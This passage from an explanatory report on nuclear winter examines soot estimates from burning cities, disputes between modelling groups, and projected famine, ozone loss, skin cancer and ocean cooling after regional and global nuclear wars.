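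| Input | Sparse fuel, weak rise | Dense fuel, strong rise | Very dense fuel, strong rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Fuel (kg per m²) | 10 | 160 | 720 |
| Share of fuel burned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Soot per unit of fuel | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | 6% | 80% | 80% |
| Soot in the stratosphere (Tg) | 0.016 | 3.3 | 15 |

The last result is almost 1,000 times the first. Differences in fuel account for a factor of 72, and differences in how much smoke rises account for a factor of about 13. The first two fuel loads come from a Livermore study and count only fuel that burns. The third is near the top of the range of 126 to 945 kg per square metre that Toon and colleagues calculated in 2007 for the 50 leading urban targets in India and Pakistan. No one expects all 100 fires to have that much fuel. The 80 percent follows from Mills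 and colleagues' assumption that rain removes a fifth of the soot as it rises, and the 6 percent comes from simulations at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The inputs that stay fixed in the table are also uncertain. The area burned in Nagasaki was only about a quarter of that in Hiroshima, although Nagasaki's bomb was more powerful, and burning a quarter of the area would produce a quarter of the soot. The 2 percent is the share of fuel that becomes fine smoke of all kinds in Redfern and colleagues' fire model, so the share that becomes black carbon could be lower. If half of the fuel in a collapsed city never burned, every total would halve.

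For 5 Tg of soot to reach the stratosphere, as in the standard estimates, the fires must burn about 240 kg of material per square metre if 2 percent of it becomes soot and 80 percent of that soot rises high enough. That is plausible for a packed city centre. Estimates for Hamburg, where bombing caused a firestorm in 1943, range from 120 to 470 kg per square metre depending on how densely the block was built, but a 1986 simulation of the same fire used only about 26.

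The full-scale war would need much less fuel per square metre than the regional war. If 4,400 weapons of 100 kt burn 87 km² each, and no fires overlap, 150 Tg of smoke requires an average of about 25 kg of fuel per square metre. That is below the usual threshold for a firestorm, so the 150 Tg figure seems to depend on smoke rising to great heights from many places where a firestorm might not form.

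### The Los Alamos challenge

Until 2018, most climate studies started with an assumed amount of soot at an assumed height. Reisner and colleagues' *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) instead modelled the fireball and the fire first. The team works at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons. They used the same war scenario as Mills and colleagues and simulated one explosion in detail over a suburb of Atlanta. They chose that site because they had good data on its buildings and vegetation and were reluctant to present a foreign city as a target.

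Their 100 fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the usual 5 Tg, because they assumed that all the fuel turned into soot. But the vast majority stayed below 12 km, and most was below 9 km, where rain removed 78 percent within two months. Effects on global temperature were small and lasted at most five years, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead put 5 Tg into the upper troposphere, as Mills and colleagues had done, it found similar climate effects, so the two groups disagree mainly about the fires rather than about how the climate responds to soot.

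Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Atlanta suburb poorly represented a South Asian city. They calculated that it held 9.1 kg of fuel per square metre over the whole simulated area and only 1.4 kg per square metre in the 13 km² around the target. The cities in their own studies held more than ten times as much. They argued that a firestorm could not form with so little fuel, so the simulation did not cover the worst case.

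Reisner and colleagues' *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) presents new simulations with more fuel. Raising the fuel load from about 10 to 40 kg per square metre doubled the soot, but raising it to 720 kg increased the soot only about sixfold because the fire ran short of oxygen. Even in the run with the most fuel, only about 6 percent of the soot rose high enough to last. The team also noted that its original assumption had exaggerated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100, since real fires turn only a small part of their fuel into soot.

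Robock's group had three further objections. They thought the simulated wind was too strong for a firestorm, but the Los Alamos team answered that its surface wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the threshold. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. The Los Alamos team considers this long enough, because light materials such as paper burn first and send up most of the soot that can reach great heights, while furniture and heavier fuel smoulder later. Finally, they objected that the model used dry, stable air, which left out the heat that clouds release. The Los Alamos team agreed that this needs more research, but suspects that rain from such clouds might remove more soot than the extra heat would lift to great heights.

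Los Alamos conceded that its simulations had not produced a firestorm. It argued that a firestorm is unlikely in India or Pakistan because most buildings there are concrete, which burns poorly and collapses into rubble that smothers the flames, whereas Hiroshima was largely wooden. Reisner later reported that he could not produce a firestorm in simulations of Los Angeles or Chicago either, even with a 100 kt weapon.

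That failure may mean that modern cities resist firestorms or that the model cannot generate one. A convincing simulation of Hiroshima or Hamburg would help show which explanation is right. The argument about concrete also needs better evidence, because images from above show roofs and walls but not the furniture, cladding and stored goods that might burn. The fuel objection is therefore now a weaker explanation for the Los Alamos result, but the objections about firestorms and clouds remain unresolved.

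### Livermore's results and the rise of smoke

Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory, simulated fires under a range of conditions. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) combines a model of individual smoke plumes with a different global climate model from the one used at Los Alamos and Colorado. When the fires burned 10 kg of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the troposphere and the average global climate did not change. When 100 fires burned 160 kg per square metre at once and behaved like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled, by 1 to 1.5°C according to ZME Science.

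The result for sparse fuel resembles the Los Alamos finding. The result for dense fuel resembles the cooling that the Rutgers and Colorado groups expect, but it assumes that firestorms form, which the Los Alamos group disputes. The effect on sunlight lasted only about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations, so a nuclear winter might be shorter than those simulations suggested. Wagman and colleagues warn that the size of the cooling is very uncertain because nobody knows the composition of the smoke well enough.

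Weather could change the outcome even for identical cities. Redfern and colleagues, including Toon, ran 16 simulations of fires with a radius of 2 or 4 km, roughly the sizes they expected from 15 and 100 kt weapons. They varied the wind, humidity and stability of the air. Moisture had the largest effect and carried the smoke higher, while strong wind and stable air kept it lower. This supports the complaint that dry air biased the Los Alamos result downward.

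Redfern and colleagues' model doesn't show how much soot would remain in the smoke as it rises. In the model, smoke cannot seed clouds and rain cannot remove it, which leaves out the main way moisture could reduce the soot. Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The fuel was logging debris at 13 kg per square metre, far less than a dense city holds, and the model left out the further rise that sunlight causes.

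### Evidence from oil wells and wildfires

In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and some scientists, including Sagan, warned that the smoke could disrupt the weather far away. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke and reported in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992) that it absorbed 75 to 80 percent of sunlight in parts of the Persian Gulf region but probably had no significant global effect. It was less black than expected and did not rise high or last long.

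The Kuwait fires showed that a large cloud of black smoke does not always lift itself into the stratosphere, but they are a weaker test of what a burning city would do. The wells burned separately for months, without the single powerful column of a firestorm. They emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, a rate at which 5 Tg (5 million tonnes) would have taken about four years.

Large wildfires provide better evidence about the later steps. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia created thunderstorms that carried smoke to about 12 km. Yu and colleagues' *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (2019) describes how sunlight then raised it to 23 km within two months. Satellites could still detect it after eight months. According to *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020), smoke from the Australian fires rose as high as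 35 km, again because sunlight heated the black carbon in it.

Fires can therefore put smoke into the stratosphere, and sunlight can lift it further, as nuclear winter models predict. These fires burned forest, where fuel is sparser than in a dense city. But they covered much larger areas than a 15 kt bomb would burn, and they happened where the stratosphere begins lower than it does over South Asia. The Canadian smoke contained only about 0.006 Tg of black carbon, so we can't tell from it how several teragrams would behave. Yu and colleagues found that this smoke lasted 40 percent less time than a standard model predicted when it ignored the chemical breakdown of organic particles in sunlight. If city smoke contained a lot of organic material, some models might keep too much of it in the air for too long.

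### The National Academies study

The National Academies review, which Congress ordered in its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, appeared in June 2025. The committee first examined classified computer models of the particles that explosions and fires would emit. It then reviewed unclassified research on what could happen over the following weeks to decades. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the cooling or the deaths for any of its four scenarios, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the prediction of a nuclear winter.

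Its main contribution is to divide the chain of events from explosion to social harm into six stages and identify what researchers still need to learn about each.

| Stage | Main uncertainties |
|---|---|
| Use and effects of weapons | Number, place and season of explosions; whether blast puts out fires or starts more |
| Fire and emissions | Fuel in modern cities; how rubble burns; proportions of black and organic carbon |
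| Rise and spread of smoke | Height of the plume; how much soot rain removes |
| Climate, oceans and ice | Response of clouds to extreme amounts of smoke; reliance on one model for the oceans |
| Ecosystems | Response to sudden cooling, since most research concerns gradual warming |
| Society and economy | Human behaviour; failures that spread through trade, finance and other linked systems |

The committee judged the uncertainty to be greater in the fire stage and in the stages that depend on human decisions. The dispute between Los Alamos and the Rutgers and Colorado groups is about fire and smoke, so better climate models alone would not resolve it. *COMBUST* (2025), a dataset that appeared a few months after the review, begins to fill one gap for American cities by estimating the mass of burnable material in buildings across the contiguous United States from 1975 to 2020. It does not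 cover India or Pakistan.

The committee also criticized earlier studies for assuming far larger exchanges than present arsenals allow, or the use of every available weapon. Ossoff (2016) had similarly argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that climate scientists relied on debatable assumptions about how states would use nuclear weapons and needed to work with military strategists. The committee recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, gather experts to write more realistic scenarios with a mix of urban and other targets. It also wanted modellers to vary the amount of soot and the height at which it enters the atmosphere, instead of using a single standard injection.

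The committee's central recommendation is a set of model intercomparison projects, in which several teams feed the same inputs into their own models, so any difference in the results must come from the models. Climate scientists have long used this method to study global warming. For nuclear war, the committee proposed a sequence of comparisons. Fire modellers would establish lower and upper limits for the soot from a given attack, climate modellers would start from those limits, and crop modellers would start from the resulting climates. If several fire models simulated the same Indian city with the same fuel and weather, the results would show how much of the present disagreement comes from the choice of Atlanta and how much from the physics. The committee did not say which of its many recommendations should come first.

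### The UN scientific panel

A second review is under way at the United Nations, where the General Assembly voted on 24 December 2024 to create an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. The panel's mandate, described on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, is broader than the American committee's. It covers radiation as well as climate, public health, agriculture and the world economy, from the first days to decades after a war. The last UN study of this kind appeared in 1988.

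The United Kingdom voted against the proposal. In the British explanation of the vote, *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Riley argued that the international community had long known the facts, and pointed to the preamble of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is a fair point about the horror of nuclear war in general, but it doesn't help determine whether to expect 0.016 Tg or 5 Tg of soot.

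The panel held its first meeting in September 2025. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told UN delegates that it had split into three working groups (Cetto 2025, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*). The first studies the physical effects, including fire and climate; the second studies the direct impacts on people, ecosystems and farming; and the third studies the economic, social and political consequences. The panel may commission new studies as well as review old ones, and it must identify where scientists agree and where they need more research.

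The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts, but by April 2026 the panel had 20 members, according to the UN disarmament chief's speech *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (Nakamitsu, 2026). The UN scheduled a session for the panel in Geneva in September 2026. On 3 December 2026 IPPNW (2026), an international federation of doctors that campaigns against nuclear weapons, urged governments to support the study and use its findings. The final report is due to reach the General Assembly in 2027.

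## How many people would starve?

Estimates of the number of people without enough food in the second year after a nuclear war range from about 255 million, with 5 teragrams of soot in the stratosphere, to more than 5 billion, with 150 teragrams. Both figures come from the same set of models, which use the amount of soot as an input. If city fires sent up only hundredths of a teragram, as the Los Alamos results suggest, cold would cause no famine. Both figures also assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers keep planting what they plant now, and different assumptions can change the total by billions.

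### How cold, dimness and drought cut harvests

A cereal plant must accumulate a certain amount of warmth before its grain ripens, so in a cold summer it grows slowly and may still be unripe when the autumn frosts arrive. Cold also slows photosynthesis and root growth and damages tissue. Weaker sunlight gives the plant less energy, and less rain leaves unirrigated fields too dry.

Crop models simulate plant growth from weather, soil and farming practice. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues, 2020) used them to test how each change in climate would affect maize after a war that produces 5 Tg of soot. In the models, cooling alone reduced world maize production by 5.0 percent, weaker sunlight by 3.7 percent, lower rainfall by 2.5 percent, and weaker heat radiation from the atmosphere to the ground by 0.9 percent. All four changes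 together reduced production by 12.1 percent, which equals the sum of the separate reductions.

The worst losses are north of 30 degrees north, where yields fall by 20 to 50 percent. This region includes the grain belts of North America, Europe and northern China, and its growing season is already short. Tropical crops can usually still ripen if temperatures drop by a degree or two. World rice production falls by only about 3 percent, because most rice grows closer to the equator.

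### Harvests and grain stocks after a regional war

Jägermeyr and colleagues ran six crop models with two sets of climate simulations and 29 years of past weather. They left out India and Pakistan because their method could not account for fallout, dead farmers or wrecked roads. In the rest of the world, annual production of maize, wheat, rice and soybean was on average 11 percent lower over five years, with the largest loss, 12 percent, in the fourth year. If the Indian and Pakistani harvests also failed completely, the average loss would be 19 percent.

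The largest fall in world crop production since 1961 was 4.6 percent, in 2012. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, examined records up to 2023 and found that worldwide falls of more than 5 percent are rare, although a typical country's production drops by about 30 percent in its worst year. Bad harvests in some countries normally coincide with good ones elsewhere, so trade can make up the difference. A nuclear winter, however, would reduce harvests in most of the big exporting countries in the same years.

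Jägermeyr and colleagues fed the losses into a model of the maize and wheat trade. In the model, each country first uses its reserves, then changes what it imports and exports, and finally consumes less. World reserves start at 2.4 months of supply and limit the fall in consumption to 1.2 percent in the first year. By the fourth year, 132 of 153 countries have used up their reserves, and world consumption is down by 13 percent.

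Poor importing countries bear most of that loss. Somalia loses 92 percent of its wheat and Niger 63 percent, while the United States loses less than 3 percent of its maize and wheat because it keeps grain it would otherwise export. About 1.3 billion people live in countries where supplies fall by more than 20 percent. Jägermeyr and colleagues did not estimate the resulting deaths, which would depend on prices, incomes and what else people had to eat.

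### From a lost harvest to people without food

In 2022 the Rutgers group and its partners estimated how many people the remaining food could support in each of the six standard soot cases, from 5 Tg to 150 Tg. They used a climate model to simulate temperature, rain and sunlight. In the worst year, the world's cropland cooled by 1.5°C in the smallest case and 14.8°C in the largest. They then used a crop model to simulate maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat, and applied the average loss of these four to every other crop. World crop calories fell by 7 percent with 5 Tg, up to half with 47 Tg and about 90 percent with 150 Tg.

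A fishery model estimated the catch at sea. The oceans cool less than the land, so fish suffer less than crops, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories. Meat, milk and egg production fell along with the supply of pasture and feed.

Next the team removed international trade. For each food, they multiplied a country's supply by the ratio of what it produces to what it uses, so a country that grows half of its wheat keeps half. They assumed that people had eaten all stored food in the first year. In the second year each country feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 kcal a day, enough for an underweight person to stay active, and everyone else gets nothing. If a country has P people and an average of C kcal per person per day, with C below 1,911, then

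people without food = P × (1 − C / 1,911)

A country of 100 million people with 1,200 kcal each a day could feed 63 million, leaving 37 million without food. The table gives the totals for all countries, using the 2010 population of 6.7 billion and assuming that people eat half the grain that livestock would have eaten.

| Soot (Tg) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food in year 2 (millions) | Share of world population |
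|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 255 | 4% |
| 16 | 52 | 926 | 14% |
| 27 | 97 | 1,426 | 21% |
| 37 | 127 | 2,081 | 31% |
| 47 | 164 | 2,512 | 37% |
| 150 | 360 | 5,341 | 80% |

If households also stopped wasting food, the last figure would fall only to 5,081 million.

The third column counts the people whom the remaining food could not support under one rule for sharing it. It is not a forecast of deaths, although the team wrote that more than 5 billion people "could die". With equal shares, everyone in the example above would get 1,200 kcal a day, slightly more than the 1,145 kcal that the team gives for a body at rest. All 100 million would lose weight, and the number of deaths would depend on how long the shortage lasted and on disease. Deaths could be higher than the count if richer people ate more than the minimum or hoarded food, or lower if trade continued or people found new food. The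 two columns of people also overlap, because the model does not subtract people the explosions had already killed.

The estimates could be too high or too low. The team used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and ran every case above 5 Tg only once. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, ultraviolet damage and the loss of pollinating insects, and it assumes that irrigation water never runs short. Its 7 percent loss in the smallest case is lower than the 11 percent that Jägermeyr and colleagues found with six models. Australia keeps a fairly good food supply even with 150 Tg, but that result depends mostly on simulated spring wheat, which provides much of the country's calories once trade stops.

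### How much depends on trade

In the model, stopping the food trade leaves 5 percent of people, some 350 million, without enough domestic food even with normal harvests and no war. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg case, where countries have switched some animal feed to human food. The estimate for the smallest war therefore depends heavily on the assumption that trade ends.

The team also calculated what would happen if the whole world shared its food equally. In the 5 Tg case, everyone would have enough, even with livestock and household waste at their usual levels. In the 47 Tg case, everyone would have enough only if people also ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home. So in a regional war, the number of hungry people could be anywhere from almost none to 2.5 billion, depending on who gets the food. In the 150 Tg case, there would be far too little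 food even if people shared it equally.

### A simple food budget

World grain stocks can cover a shortfall for a time that depends on its size. With 2.4 months of supply in store,

months covered = 2.4 / share of harvest lost

A 12 percent loss would use up the stocks in 20 months, a 50 percent loss in about five months and a 90 percent loss in less than three. This assumes governments can move grain to wherever it is needed and nobody hoards it.

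Some countries store much more food. According to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025), the United States could feed its population for 21 to 22 months from its September stocks, just before the maize and soybean harvest, and for almost 70 months from its December stocks. To make the food last that long, Americans would have to ration themselves to 2,100 kcal a day, cut waste sharply and stop using edible crops for feed and fuel.

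Livestock feed could provide the most extra food for people. People eat a little over two-fifths of the world's crops directly, by dry weight, and livestock eat at least a third. Animals turn only part of the energy in their feed into meat or milk, so people get more calories by eating the grain themselves. Biofuels are a smaller source, with ethanol and plant oil equivalent to about 5 percent of food calories.

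In 2010 the world's food supply was 2,855 kcal per person per day, of which households wasted about 20 percent. The table below applies the Rutgers group's estimates of lost supply to that figure and shows each person's daily intake in the second year if everyone received an equal share. Both columns count the ethanol and oil from biofuels as food.

| Soot (Tg) | Animals fed as before (kcal) | Half of the feed grain goes to people (kcal) |
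|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,100 | 2,590 |
| 16 | 1,740 | 2,150 |
| 27 | 1,520 | 1,890 |
| 47 | 1,160 | 1,450 |
| 150 | 430 | 520 |

Redirecting half of the feed to people turns a shortage into a surplus in the 16 Tg case and very nearly closes the gap in the 27 Tg case, measured against a need of 1,911 kcal. In the largest case it adds less than 100 kcal, because the feed crops fail too. The gain also varies greatly by country. In the 5 Tg case, the calories available in the United States rise by 71 percent, while India, which feeds little grain to animals, gains almost nothing. American maize would help hungry people in other countries only if ships still carried it there.

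### What newer crop studies add

A different crop model gives similar losses. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) simulated six major crops and found that, in the worst year, world calorie production fell by 23 percent with 16 Tg of soot, 53 percent with 47 Tg and 85 percent with 150 Tg. Much of this research uses the same few climate simulations, so the agreement is stronger evidence about how crops would respond than about how the climate would change.

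Soot also destroys ozone, which would let more ultraviolet light reach crops and could delay their recovery. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025) estimated that annual maize production would fall by 7 percent with 5 Tg of soot and by 80 percent with 150 Tg, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. The ultraviolet damage would peak six to eight years after the war, when the sky was clearing but the ozone layer was still thin, and could reduce production by a further 7 percent. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, published a year later, still lists the effect on crops as not yet quantified.

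Traditional crop varieties would not necessarily cope better than commercial ones. Over generations, farmers have adapted these varieties, known as landraces, to the climate of a particular district. McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues modelled barley, maize, rice and sorghum in *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe* (2025) and found that landraces could be poorly suited to their home districts after the climate changed.

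Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, were the first to check the models by growing staple crops under nuclear winter conditions. They used growth chambers set to the light and temperature expected in an extreme case. At 18 to 20°C, as in the tropics, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 percent of the world average, and canola and potatoes also grew well. In the dim light expected at a temperate site, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers could still pick the grain by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. No existing crop model includes this kind of failure, so estimates for wheat in cooler countries may be too optimistic. The experiment was very small, with six pots of wheat in the tropical chamber and one each of canola and potato.

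### Could people adapt?

Critics of the largest famine estimates object that billions of starving people would change how they farm and eat. The Rutgers group acknowledged that it left out most such adaptation. Much of the research on how people could adapt comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies and promotes emergency foods.

Farmers could start by planting different crops. In Blouin and colleagues' simulations, mild cooling favours planting more rice and maize in places that stay warm, while severe cooling requires hardy crops such as rapeseed. With 150 Tg, the best choice of crops raises output from 15 percent of normal to about 30 percent, which would save many lives but not prevent famine. *A Transfer of Agricultural Practices from North to Equatorial Regions* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2025) suggests that tropical farmers could adopt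 cold-hardy crops and simple frost protection from the north. Shi and colleagues found that planting faster-maturing maize as temperatures changed could raise production by 10 percent over the recovery period, but they warn that there might not be enough of the right seed. They propose preparing kits of seed and instructions for each region in advance.

ALLFED's broadest estimate combines such changes with food that needs little or no sunlight. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models the 150 Tg case month by month for ten years. Its emergency foods are cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, crops from 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses (nearly the area of Mexico), sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The table gives the share of the world's minimum calorie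 needs that people could meet in the worst month.

| Measures, each row adding to the one above | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15% | – |
| Less waste; feed and biofuel crops redirected within a year | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stocks; people take priority over animals | 51% | 69% |
| Emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

The first figure is close to the Rutgers group's result under similar assumptions. The last would mean enough food for everyone. Trade raises the figure from 68 to 109 percent because it moves food from places that can produce it to places that can't. In the model, Nigeria stores so little food that, without trade, the emergency foods arrive too late to prevent much of the starvation.

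Richards tested an even harsher case for farming, in which every crop dies at once and none can grow again. He found that gas-fed bacteria could supply the United States with enough calories using about 16 percent of its annual natural gas and 6 percent of its electricity, in new factories costing $530 billion. The country could probably build the factories just before its food stocks ran out, even if the disaster came in September. Growing crops indoors under lamps would take almost seven times as much electricity as the country now generates. Gas-fed bacteria don't yet provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

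But Richards assumed that the disaster harmed nothing except agriculture. In the war that produces 150 Tg, the United States is one of the main targets, so it would lose engineers, steelworks and gas pipelines that his plan requires. Rivers and colleagues also left out damage to infrastructure, continued fighting, the collapse of banks and the loss of trade in fertilizer and seed. They describe their results as an upper limit on how many people would survive the famine. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which designs balanced diets from emergency foods, names the state of industry, energy and trade after the war as major uncertainties.

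These studies show that a famine on the scale of the Rutgers estimate is not physically inevitable. They don't estimate how likely shattered countries would be to ration food, build factories and keep exporting. Adaptation is much more plausible after a regional war, when most industrial countries would be intact and redirecting animal feed to people could make up much of the food shortfall. Preparation would make adaptation more likely in either case. The 109 percent result assumes that governments spend $30 million to $300 million beforehand on technical work and plans for emergency foods.

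### Export bans and the price of food

A government that fears shortages at home has a strong reason to stop food exports. India accounts for about a third of the world's rice trade. When it restricted exports, officially to protect its own food supply, rice prices rose by double-digit percentages within a year, according to *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024). Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted grain shipments through the Black Sea and worsened that year's food crisis. An 11 percent fall in world harvests lasting five years would be a much larger shock than either of these.

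In Jägermeyr and colleagues' model, countries ban exports only after their reserves are empty. Real governments might act sooner, so shortages in importing countries could begin before the second or third year. Even without bans, exporters would have less to sell. In *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found that many countries would lose 50 to 100 percent of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight. When they modelled an infrastructure failure that reduced yields by a similar amount, most countries lost 25 to 50 percent. The loss of sunlight is more disruptive because its damage is less evenly spread.

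High prices would help somewhat by encouraging farmers to plant more land and discouraging people from feeding grain to animals, but they would also make food unaffordable for the poor. In *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026), cereal prices rise more than tenfold in several scenarios. Misjudging the size of the shock makes the harm worse, and underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it. A government that expected the cold to pass in a year might let people eat grain they would need in the third year.

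In September 2026, Jehn proposed in *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* that countries agree in advance on trade rules for such an emergency. He also wants governments to pay for pilot production of foods that need little sunlight. A trade agreement might persuade an exporter with a modest surplus to keep selling, but it would be much harder to enforce in a country whose own people were going hungry.

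### Famine compared with blast and fallout

Brian Toon of the University of Colorado roughly ranked the causes of death in the outline for a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society, which together could destroy world agriculture, might kill ten times as many people as the explosions.

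The Rutgers group's estimates fit the second step. In its six cases, the number of people without food is 9 to 18 times the number of direct deaths. This support is not independent, since Toon helped write that study, and the number of people without food is not a count of deaths.

The ordering applies to wars in which many cities burn. Daugherty and colleagues calculated that in an attack on missile silos, fallout could kill far more people than blast and fire. Famine could also kill fewer people than blast. For example, the National Academies' regional war scenario has so few explosions near large towns that it might produce too little soot to damage harvests worldwide. Many people outside the region would then starve only if the war disrupted the food trade in some other way.

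## What would happen to ecosystems?

The cold and dim light that would shrink harvests would also affect forests, rivers and seas, and damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light. Models predict the effects on ozone and the oceans in fair detail, but they use the same disputed soot estimates as the famine studies. For land and fresh water, researchers rely mostly on evidence from volcanic eruptions, wildfires and global warming. The effects of radioactivity are easier to observe because people have already contaminated some landscapes, though none on the scale of a nuclear war.

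### How a war would destroy ozone

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs about 90 percent of the sun's ultraviolet-B (UV-B), the radiation that causes most sunburn. Nuclear explosions could destroy ozone in two ways. The first involves nitrogen oxides, which form when a fireball heats the air so strongly that its nitrogen and oxygen combine. In the stratosphere they react with ozone (O₃) and single oxygen atoms (O):

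NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Nitric oxide (NO) is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one molecule can destroy many ozone molecules. Predictions of ozone loss made in the 1980s assumed large amounts of nitrogen oxides and left out smoke.

Soot reduces ozone mainly by heating the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. It also blocks some of the light that splits ordinary oxygen molecules, the first step in making new ozone, and strengthens another ozone-destroying cycle, which involves hydrogen compounds. *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Bardeen, Kinnison and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to include the effect of smoke on these light-driven reactions in a modern climate model. With 150 Tg of soot, the modeled global ozone loss peaked at 75 percent and lasted 15 years. That is more than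 the 1980s studies predicted. With 5 Tg, the loss was 25 percent and recovery took 12 years.

The estimate of ozone loss from a regional war may be too low. In 2025, Yook and colleagues accounted for chlorine and bromine from burning cities and for reactions on organic particles. They found that 5 Tg of soot would destroy about 40 percent of the world's ozone and more than 80 percent over the Arctic. The National Academies committee had criticized earlier ozone studies for neglecting organic particles.

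Soot from a nuclear war would block ultraviolet light at first, but it would also thin the ozone layer, letting more through once the smoke cleared. After a war that produced 5 Tg of soot, UV-B at the ground would peak in about the second year. After a 150 Tg war, smoke would first cut UV-B by about 90 percent. UV-B would rise to about 40 percent above normal only in the eighth and ninth years, when most of the soot had gone but the ozone was still thin. In Bardeen and colleagues' simulation, the ultraviolet index passes 35 in the tropics; the World Health Organization calls anything above 11 "extreme".

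### Skin cancer

*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, by Shu Xu and colleagues, is the first global estimate of what this would do to people's skin. The team took UV-B levels from the 2021 and 2025 simulations and calculated deaths from skin cancer with a simple relationship:

change in deaths / normal deaths = C × (change in UV dose / normal UV dose)

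C is the percentage by which deaths rise when the dose rises by 1 percent. The team adjusted the result for age and skin colour. They counted deaths over a century because a few years of strong sunlight raise a person's risk for life. They used the world population in the year 2000 and assumed that nobody changed their habits or died from the war or famine.

| Simulation | Change in deaths by its end | Change in deaths over a century |
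|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg (2021) | +5,300 in 15 years | +21,200 |
| 5 Tg (2025) | +9,800 in 10 years | +75,000 |
| 150 Tg (2021) | −8,500 in 15 years | −15,800 |

Skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000, so even the highest estimate of extra deaths over a century is only about equal to one normal year's deaths. The Rutgers famine study found 255 million people without food in the 5 Tg case, 3,400 times that estimate. Xu and colleagues agree that skin cancer would not be a leading cause of death. The fall in skin cancer deaths in the 150 Tg case is no real benefit, because most of the people counted would probably have starved.

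Sunburn would be a more immediate nuisance. In the worst years, people with fair to light brown skin would start to redden after less than 15 minutes outdoors without protection in most regions. This would affect farmers trying to save a harvest. Ultraviolet light could also harm wild plants and animals, but nobody has yet estimated by how much.

### A colder ocean that stays cold

Harrison and colleagues' *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* (2022) simulated wars producing 5 to 150 Tg of soot. In the largest war, the sea surface cooled by about 6°C by the fourth year. Cold water is dense and sinks, so the well-mixed layer at the top of the ocean deepened from 75 m to more than 200 m. The Atlantic current system that carries warm water north and returns cold water at depth temporarily became five times as strong. Arctic sea ice grew by 10 million square kilometres, or more than 50%, and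 reached coasts that are usually ice-free.

Sunlight returned to normal after about ten years, but the ocean had not recovered by then. Harrison and colleagues estimated the recovery time at each depth by dividing how much colder than normal the water still was by how fast it was warming. The top 100 m would need 15 to 20 years, and water at 200 to 400 m about 80 years. At around 600 m, the water was still getting colder when the simulation ended, 30 years after the war. They expect recovery to take hundreds of years at depth, and think the extra sea ice could last for thousands of years because ice reflects sunlight, which helps keep it frozen.

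The longest of these times are extrapolations from a 30-year run, and the simulation left out man-made global warming, which would melt some of the ice. But the sea ice result has some historical support. Volcanic eruptions probably triggered the Little Ice Age, a cold period that began in the late 13th century, and Arctic ice stayed expanded for centuries. The largest of those eruptions blocked less than a third as much sunlight as the 150 Tg war would.

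### Plankton, shells and fish

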